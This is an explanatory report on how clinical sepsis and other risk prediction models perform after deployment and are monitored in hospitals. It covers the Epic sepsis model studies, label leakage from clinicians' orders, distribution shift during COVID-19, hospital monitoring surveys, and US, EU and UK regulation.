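| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they ignored repeat alerts. If they responded to every alert, they would examine 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

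Doctors were already treating many of the patients in the table. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% still got antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not gotten antibiotics in time, the group an alert could most plausibly have helped.

Epic replied that the hospital had set a low threshold, which produces more false alerts. The hospital's threshold was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a smaller study in South Carolina that linked the model to fewer sepsis deaths.

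A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and the Michigan study defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, accepts Epic's analysis as valid under its own definition, but considers that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. Because the two evaluations differed in hospital, years and outcome definition, comparing them cannot show how much of the loss in performance came from distribution shift.

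### Predictions made after treatment had begun

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:20 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, and at 10:40 its score crosses the alert threshold. At 11:05 new laboratory results complete the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every prediction made before the criteria were met will record 25 minutes of warning, although the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

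In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated a sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They gave each hospitalisation the highest score the model had produced up to a chosen point. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

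| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes alerts for patients who already had sepsis. The result in the second row is similar to the earlier Michigan result. In the third row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, no more than among patients in general, so an alert did not indicate a higher risk of sepsis. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

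Reliance on doctors' orders probably accounts for only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, presumably because less data is available early in a stay. Using each patient's highest score may also have contributed. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If the patients without sepsis were scored over their whole stays, they had far more chances to reach a high score, which could bring the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model ranked patients fairly well at any given hour.

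An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognised sepsis. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that some tests follow a routine screening protocol, and that a doctor may suspect sepsis well before ordering anything. In Michigan the first order was for lactate in 47% of the sepsis cases, and 38% of lactate orders came from preset bundles of tests. Cutting off the predictions at the first order may therefore be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others. For a hospital that wants earlier antibiotics, though, the third row is much more relevant than the first.

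### Other hospitals and the updated model

Cull and colleagues (2023) reported better results for the original model, with an AUROC of 0.83 and 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after alerts began. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider the mortality result prone to bias because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and hospital staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 recorded patients die, mortality is 20%. If staff also record 25 milder cases who all survive, mortality falls to 16%, although the same number of patients die.

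*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study from two county emergency departments, reached the opposite conclusion, that the original model missed too many cases to be useful. It adds that random alerts would have had similar specificity and negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alert who are free of sepsis). This comparison counts less against the model than it may seem to, because when sepsis is uncommon, random alerts for a few patients score well on both measures. Most patients without an alert are free of sepsis whatever the method.

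Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each customer trains the model further on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use during 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

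| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
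| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site (the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84), and its performance fell little when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order. But the same score indicated very different levels of risk at different sites, even after local training. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients whom a threshold of 14 caught.

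The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model detected from 60% to about 42%.

Dutta and colleagues ran the updated version silently at nine hospitals around Boston, in 198,494 encounters. Their results show that the AUROC depends strongly on whom and what researchers count.

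| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, all encounters | 0.89 |
| US hospital-quality definition, all encounters | 0.94 |
| US public-health surveillance definition, all encounters | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 |
| Sepsis-3 within 8 hours, predictions in the emergency department | 0.90 |
| Sepsis-3 within 8 hours, predictions in intensive care | 0.76 |

Changing only the definition shifted the AUROC by up to 0.09, more than twice the average loss between internal and external tests in the systematic review of intensive-care models. The choice of patients mattered even more. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The model did far worse in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal measurements. The AUROC also depends on whether encounters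 or predictions are counted. At Emory, Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 when they counted each encounter once, but 0.76 when they counted each prediction.

Dutta and colleagues also report that performance held up before treatment, unlike that of the original model in the study by Kamran and colleagues. For Sepsis-3, however, they dated onset to the order for a culture or antibiotics, so removing predictions made after those orders could hardly change the result. The AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence, because it was already, in effect, a figure for predictions made before antibiotics. Removing predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged 21% of encounters, and only one in nine flagged patients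 had sepsis.

### The pandemic and a model switched off

The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues described the episode as a case of distribution shift in a 2021 letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

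| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Cancelled operations caused part of the rise in the last row by keeping healthier patients out of hospital beds. They can't explain all of it, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have made up only 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise must come from patients who were sicker or had a different disease.

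Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the extra alerts were wrong. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some alerts may have correctly identified very sick patients for whom the usual response to bacterial sepsis was unsuitable. A monitor that compares predictions over time would have detected the change, but it couldn't have shown whether the alerts were correct. The hospital had to decide whether to pause the model without knowing this, and pausing it removed the correct alerts along with the false ones.

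### Separating time from data feeds

A model can also lose accuracy because a hospital's live data differ from its research records. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this with a Michigan model of each patient's daily risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They developed the model on a research database that receives records between a day and a week late. For daily use, they built a second feed with a delay of under eight hours, then ran the model for a year without using its estimates in patient care.

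After the year was over, they extracted the same patients again from the research database. This gave them three sets of results.

| | 2019–20, research data | 2020–21, research data | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The first two columns differ only in time and the last two only in the data feed, so the total loss splits into two parts:

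0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

By this calculation, the live feed, not the passage of time, caused the whole loss in ranking performance. The paper's summary presents this as the main finding, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 188 patients in the second year had the infection, and the 95% interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss.

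The Brier score leads to the opposite conclusion, that nearly all the change was due to time, but it is hard to interpret here. Only 0.6% of patients in the first year had the infection, so predicting zero risk for everyone would have scored about 0.006, far better than the model's 0.163. The model's outputs were evidently not realistic probabilities even in the first year, and the paper overstates its calibration by calling it "fair".

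The individual records are more convincing evidence than either total. The live feed failed on 10 days. The two feeds gave risk scores more than 0.5 apart for 46 patients, and 41 of them were in the hospital on many of the days when the live feed failed. When the team replaced the live feed's medication histories with those from the research database, the AUROC over the first half of the year rose from 0.769 to 0.787. A hospital can repair faults like these without retraining the model. Experiments on eICU and MIMIC-IV can't reveal them, because both databases contain only data assembled afterwards.

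### Six models over several years in Germany

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) follows models that predict delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and kidney injury at a community hospital and a specialised heart and diabetes centre. The team, which included staff of the software company Dedalus, trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on records up to 2017 or 2018, then tested the unchanged models on each later year until 2021. The study simulated deployment using stored records, so the models did not influence anyone's care.

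The AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models. For kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration drifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. The team judged the drift harmless because it did not reduce the models' net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic.

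Unlike the Michigan episode, these results show that a model trained on a hospital's own patients can remain stable for years. The evidence is weaker for sepsis than for the other outcomes. The team identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which don't record time of onset, so an alert counted as correct even if it came after staff had made the diagnosis. A model could have started detecting sepsis later without any change in its AUROC. The team removed inputs that typically appear only after clinicians suspect the condition, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Sepsis was also rare, at 1.5% and 2.1% of cases, which makes a moderate decline in performance hard to detect.

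### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" label

*Artificial Intelligence Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Learns to Say "I Don't Know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduced COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can decline to make a prediction. A neural network condenses the patient's record into a short list of numbers. COMPOSER then uses conformal prediction, the ranking method behind prediction sets, to compare that list with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis.

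Suppose a new record is more unusual than 98% of the examples with sepsis and 97% of those without it. The software calculates a risk only if a record fits at least one of these groups. With a cut-off of 95%, this record fits neither, so the software labels the patient indeterminate. The cause may be a typing error, missing measurements or an unfamiliar kind of patient, and staff have to find out which.

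The team developed and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients from two US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953 in intensive care and between 0.938 and 0.945 in emergency departments. The software labelled as indeterminate about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. By contrast, withholding a mortality model's least confident predictions mostly affects the sick. Even so, 8% is a substantial share, and a nurse who took "indeterminate" to mean "no sepsis" would be wrong about those patients.

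Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied a sepsis prediction model in use at two emergency departments in San Diego (*Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival*, 2024). They compared the 705 days before nurses began receiving alerts with the 145 days afterwards, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. They used the earlier period to forecast outcomes without the alerts, and estimated that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis treatments was 5.0 percentage points higher.

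The study cannot show whether abstention contributed to any of these results, because the hospital introduced the model, the alert and the indeterminate label together, and no group of patients had the same model without the label. To isolate the effect of abstention, researchers would have to show predictions for a random half of the indeterminate patients and withhold them for the rest.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall in deaths came from the alerts. The extra 5% of patients who got full treatment could account for all of it only if their risk of death fell by 38 percentage points, which is implausibly large. Earlier treatment may have helped other patients too. But the dilution that Dutta and colleagues describe could also have contributed, because mortality would have fallen by the same 17% if staff had begun to record about a fifth more cases, all mild.

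### A delirium model at a second hospital

A model from Mount Sinai in New York is a recent counter-example to the claim that models fail when they are moved to new settings. It uses structured records and the text of clinical notes to estimate the risk of delirium in patients aged 60 or older outside intensive care. The developers trained it on admissions from 2016 to 2020 and tested it in live use from March 2023 (OR Manager, *Study*, 2025). It alerts a specially trained team, which assesses the patient and plans treatment (Mount Sinai, *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes*). Monthly detection of delirium rose from 4.4% to 17.2% at the first hospital (Healthcare Innovation, *Mount Sinai Deploys AI Model to Improve Delirium Detection*).

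The developers then ran the model at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining it. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open*.

| | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 72.6 | 75.8 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Positive predictive value | 19.4% | 25.9% |

Detection at the second hospital rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the model went live. The patients differed in age, dementia and reasons for admission, so the small loss of 0.03 is encouraging. Yesil overstates this result by calling it proof that models of this kind keep their accuracy across hospitals, because both hospitals belong to one health system, which probably makes their records and notes more alike than those of eICU and MIMIC-IV. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

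The way hospitals find delirium may also inflate the AUROC. Staff often overlook it, and the alert sends a trained team to the patients the model flags. In an invented example, the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and the team finds delirium in 50 of them. Another 80 patients have delirium but no alert, and staff notice only 10 of these cases. In the records, the model caught 50 of 60 cases, or 83%, but it actually caught 50 of 130, or 38%. The doubling of detection suggests that many cases had gone unrecorded before. If staff still overlook delirium in patients without an alert, the published AUROC is too high, perhaps at both hospitals.

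### When an alert changes the outcome

Delirium alerts can make a model look better than it is by leading staff to diagnose cases they would otherwise have missed. An alert that leads to successful treatment makes a model look worse than it is, because the treatment prevents the outcome the model predicted. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment, and misses another 10 who develop it. If staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 cases, the model's measured sensitivity is 67% (20 of 30 cases) instead of 80% (40 of 50).

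| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If staff act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 20 |
| Missed patients who develop sepsis | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but its recorded performance is much worse in the second because 20 correct warnings now look like false alarms. A monitor that tracks outcomes could therefore flag a model as failing while it is saving lives. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the model would give patients of this kind lower scores, because few of them are recorded as developing sepsis. Staff would get fewer warnings, and the kind of cases that treatment had prevented would start to occur again.

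Sepsis alerts can also inflate a model's measured performance. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both helps create the label that counts the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their results. They compared sepsis rates with those from before the new version and found no significant difference. This comparison could miss a problem if prevented cases and newly labelled ones cancelled out. The hospitals had also used alerts from the old version for years, so the earlier rates were subject to the same influence.

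A silent run avoids both distortions because nobody sees the predictions. Yang, Jiao and colleagues recommend it for judging whether a model recognises patients before clinicians do. However, patients get no benefit from the model during a silent run, and the run can't show how staff would respond to the predictions. It is also difficult to arrange once a hospital depends on a model. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently, but the four health systems were already using the alerts in patient care.

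Once a model is in use, a hospital could withhold a random share of its alerts. The hospital would then have a comparison group for as long as it used the model, and could measure the benefit of the alerts as well as their accuracy. However, some patients would miss a warning that might have helped them. The estimates would also be rough. If the model raised alerts for 1,000 patients a year and the hospital withheld one in ten, it would have 100 patients from whom to estimate the positive predictive value. If the true value were 20%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

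Expert review can correct some of the labels without withholding anything. Yang, Jiao and colleagues propose that reviewers see only what was in the record at a given hour, without the model's output, and judge whether the patient was already deteriorating. This would keep a correct warning from being labelled false when treatment then succeeds. Reviews take clinicians' time, so hospitals could review only a sample of patients, and reviewers will sometimes disagree. Reviewers also can't tell what would have happened to a patient who did not yet show signs of deterioration, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

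## Surveys of monitoring practice and the rules that govern it

The hospitals in the studies above have research teams that check models and publish the results, but to learn what ordinary hospitals do, researchers have to survey them. The main US source is a yearly questionnaire about information technology from the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group, which invites the chief executive of every US hospital to take part. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers for the federal government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The latest round, which ran from April to September 2024, drew replies from 2,253 non-federal acute-care hospitals, a response rate of 51%.

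### What hospitals report

In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of these hospitals predicted inpatient risks, a category that includes sepsis, and 80% had at least one model from the supplier of their record software. The survey asked these hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

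| | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The few hospitals missing from each row presumably answered "none". Far more hospitals said they didn't know than answered "none", although the questionnaire goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person can't say whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse who doubts an alert may not know whom to tell.

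Between the two years, the share of users that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that had tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The 2023 survey did not ask about monitoring.

Hospitals vary widely around these averages. The last three columns of the next table give percentages of the hospitals that use models, and appear to count a hospital only if it checked all or most of its models. A critical access hospital has fewer than 25 beds and is far from any other hospital.

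| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses models | Checks accuracy | Checks bias | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Leading record-software vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Multiplying the first and last columns suggests that about 14% of independent hospitals use predictive models and monitor most of them, compared with 53% of system members. The gap between the two groups in accuracy checks grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Hospital size matters less than system membership. Among hospitals that use models, 65% of those with fewer than 100 beds checked accuracy, compared with 74% of the largest.

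Local testing also depends on money and expertise. An earlier study in *Health Affairs*, based on the 2023 survey, found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where the lead author works, adds that well-funded hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used outside developers' models. Yet hospitals using outside models have more need to test for distribution shift, because those models are more likely to be applied to patients unlike the ones they were trained on.

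### What a reported check leaves open

The survey did not ask how many patients a hospital tested a model on, how often it repeated the test or what it did about a bad result. A hospital that compared predictions with outcomes every month and one that did so only once, before installation, could both report that they had evaluated accuracy. Even a careful test can mislead, as with the sepsis model that Kamran and colleagues studied. It looked accurate over whole stays but did no better than guessing before doctors' first orders, so a hospital that tested it only on whole stays could truthfully report an evaluation without having found the problem.

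Under this wording, a system member could also answer yes if the system had tested the model at a different hospital, so the high figures for members do not show that each one tested the model on its own patients. "Most models" also need not include the sepsis model, since 61% of users also had models for billing and 67% for scheduling.

Almost half the hospitals did not reply. Based on features such as size, ownership and region, Chang and colleagues gave more weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that responded less often. This weighting can't correct for hospitals' reluctance to answer questions about checks they don't make.

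Later papers sometimes make the survey results look worse than they are. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of US regulation, states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after installation, and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, another analysis of the survey, also reports 58.1%, which matches the share of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. Another 20% monitored some or a few. Chang and colleagues list no survey questions about drift detection.

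A review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use seems to contradict the survey. None of the 12 reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. These results deserve less weight than the survey because their source, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), is a one-page summary that does not identify the review.

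Both findings could be true. A data team can monitor a model without any formal role for clinicians, and an article about a launch may leave out what happened later. Yesil's title equates missing descriptions with missing oversight. The sample is also small. If a fifth of all such studies described continuing oversight, 12 chosen at random would include none about 7% of the time.

### How a monitoring programme works

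Stanford Health Care has a monitoring framework that covers system integrity, performance and impact. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) mention it as a practical example in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Failures described earlier show why a hospital might separate the three. The live data feed that broke down on ten days in Michigan was a system fault, and the model was unchanged. A drop in AUROC or calibration is a loss of performance. A model can also perform well without any impact, for instance if it mostly flags patients who are already getting antibiotics.

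Stanford researchers had earlier built software that could support such checks, and *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes it. When a clinician clicks a button in the medical record, the software collects the patient's current data, runs the model and returns the prediction to the same screen. It can also run a model silently, without showing clinicians the prediction, and separate modules track performance over time. The team tested it by running twelve models silently in Stanford's Epic system.

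Brawand and colleagues name only the framework's three parts. They do not say how often Stanford checks a model, who acts on a poor result or what result would lead the hospital to withdraw it. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, are more specific about who should act, but they propose a programme rather than report on one in operation. They divide the work into four approaches.

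| Approach | What staff do | Who leads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Train models on relationships that are likely to last | Data scientists, with clinicians | No model withstands every shift |
| Preemptive | Look out for planned changes and adapt models beforehand | Clinicians, informatics and IT staff | Takes many hours and misses unannounced changes |
| Responsive | Track data and performance, and update models that decline | Data scientists, with clinicians | May prompt updates that make no difference to care |
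| Reactive | Investigate complaints from users | Clinicians, informatics and IT staff | Patients may be at risk before anyone notices |

The Boston hospital knew in advance about its new measurement codes in 2008 and new diagnosis codes in 2015, so preemptive work could have prevented the damage these changes did to models. But hospitals have long relied on complaints by default, according to Davis and colleagues. Complaints work better for false alerts than for missed cases. Michigan's nurses noticed the flood of sepsis alerts in April 2020, but a missed case produces no alert for staff to notice.

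When performance drops, Davis and colleagues want the monitoring system to trigger an update. If the update does not restore acceptable performance, the analytics team or a governing body would review the model, and staff could disable it. Davis and colleagues give no number for "acceptable", so each hospital has to choose its own, preferably before clinicians depend on a failing model.

### Rules in the United States

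The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the main federal regulator of medical devices, including software that counts as a device. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the agency built its rules for devices that stay the same after approval. But a prediction model can fail without changing, because the patients or the records around it change.

Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025). The FDA also lets manufacturers get approval in advance for certain later changes to an algorithm, under a predetermined change control plan (Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025)). Such a plan speeds up a correction once someone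 has discovered that the model needs one.

Neither power requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients. A Section 522 order applies to the manufacturer, and the FDA decides whether to issue one. In 2025 the agency asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and acknowledged that the evidence it usually relies on was not designed to predict how these devices behave in changing conditions.

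*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Brawand and colleagues repeat the figure and date it to 2021. Many more AI devices have been authorised since then, so the figure may no longer hold.

It is also unclear how far these rules apply to sepsis scores. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, provided that clinicians can review the basis for its advice and that other conditions are met. A score whose formula the vendor keeps secret does not fit that condition well, so it may still count as a device. Even so, a hospital should not assume that the FDA has examined its sepsis model.

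Rules for medical-record software are another way to regulate prediction models, since most hospitals get models from their record vendor, but the government has proposed loosening these rules. According to ECRI's *AI resources*, the proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) also describes federal requirements as narrowing and says hospital leaders are responsible for checking tools before buying them.

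#### The contract with ECRI

On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the non-profit safety organisation ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable, value or names. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has received the first reports.

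Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of hospitals would supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent reports, with recruitment continuing until March 2027. Yesil's claim that the gap in monitoring is "now closing" is premature, because the project is still recruiting. The contract concerns devices, so it may leave out a sepsis score that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

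Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before installing a tool, who has the authority to switch it off. Health Data Management divides this into three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit and declaring it safe to use again. In the survey, 74% of the hospitals that use models had more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter had four. With that many, each can reasonably expect another to act, so hospitals need to settle who makes these decisions.

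### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, both medical-device law and the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, can apply to clinical software. The UK has its own rules for medical devices. Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that the EU, the UK and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from the approval stage into real-world use, through conditional authorisation and duties to monitor. Harvey expects patients to benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring, and warns that a decline in a model's performance at a new hospital can go unnoticed for months.

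Whether the law covers a hospital's sepsis score, and whether anyone must test the score for shift on local patients, depends on how the law classifies the product and which duties come with that class. A manufacturer could, in principle, meet a duty to monitor its product by using results pooled from many hospitals, which might hide a failure at one of them.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that one NHS trust, a British public hospital organisation, based on problems in its own AI projects, including gaps in monitoring. The projects involved software that reads scans, mainly for fractures. The trust does not count its early use of the checklist as independent validation. Models that predict sepsis from patient records would need further checks, such as whether staff still order the same tests.

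### Who should do the testing

In the US, hospitals and manufacturers disagree about who should do more of the monitoring. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and for help with measurement infrastructure. According to MedTech Dive, the AHA wants manufacturers' duties to range from occasional revalidation to continuous surveillance, partly because hospitals struggle to find flaws in models they cannot inspect. But it also asked the FDA to focus on diagnosis and treatment rather than clinical decision support, a category that could include many hospital risk scores.

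Manufacturers' associations oppose new rules specific to AI, arguing that the quality-management rules for all medical devices already require monitoring after sale (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*).

The case for testing a model at every hospital rests on evidence that its performance varies between them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that hospitals should evaluate a model where they will use it, and gives Epic's first sepsis model as an example of what happens when they don't. In the eICU study by Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, the model did well at new hospitals on average but much worse at some of them. A central test that reported only the average would not have revealed the poor performance at those hospitals.

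The argument against this is that small hospitals have too few patients as well as too few staff. Suppose a small hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients a year, of whom 30 develop sepsis. If the model catches 80% of cases, the margin of error on that figure after a year would be about 14 percentage points. Narrowing it to five points would take about 250 cases, or more than eight years, and by then the model, the patients and the software would probably have changed. A hospital with 30 times as many patients could collect that many cases in just over three months.

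Someone must also review charts to establish which patients had sepsis. Brawand and colleagues propose a way to choose the most informative charts, and in some of their tests it made estimates 10% to 40% more precise than a simpler method did. This would save reviewers time, but it would not increase the number of sepsis cases at a small hospital.

Small hospitals can still detect large errors. In the eICU study, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. At a hospital with 30 cases, a model with a ratio of 0.56 would predict about 54, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A model with a ratio of 1.43 would predict 21, and one year's data would be barely enough to suggest an error. This check needs only a total, but it would miss a model that predicted the right number of cases in the wrong patients.

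Several proposals fall between testing every model at every hospital and leaving testing to vendors. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, would have inspectors examine only devices whose results give objective grounds for concern. That would cost less, but a hospital that doesn't monitor its model is unlikely to notice or report such grounds. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in an advisory on heart and stroke care, recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. Runquist suggests a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients.

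Small hospitals could also pool their data. Forty hospitals like the one in the example would together have 1,200 sepsis cases a year, enough to measure average sensitivity to within about two percentage points. A vendor or an organisation such as ECRI could do the calculations and look for hospitals that differ clearly from the rest. For the comparison to work, the hospitals would need to supply outcomes from their records and all define sepsis in the same way.
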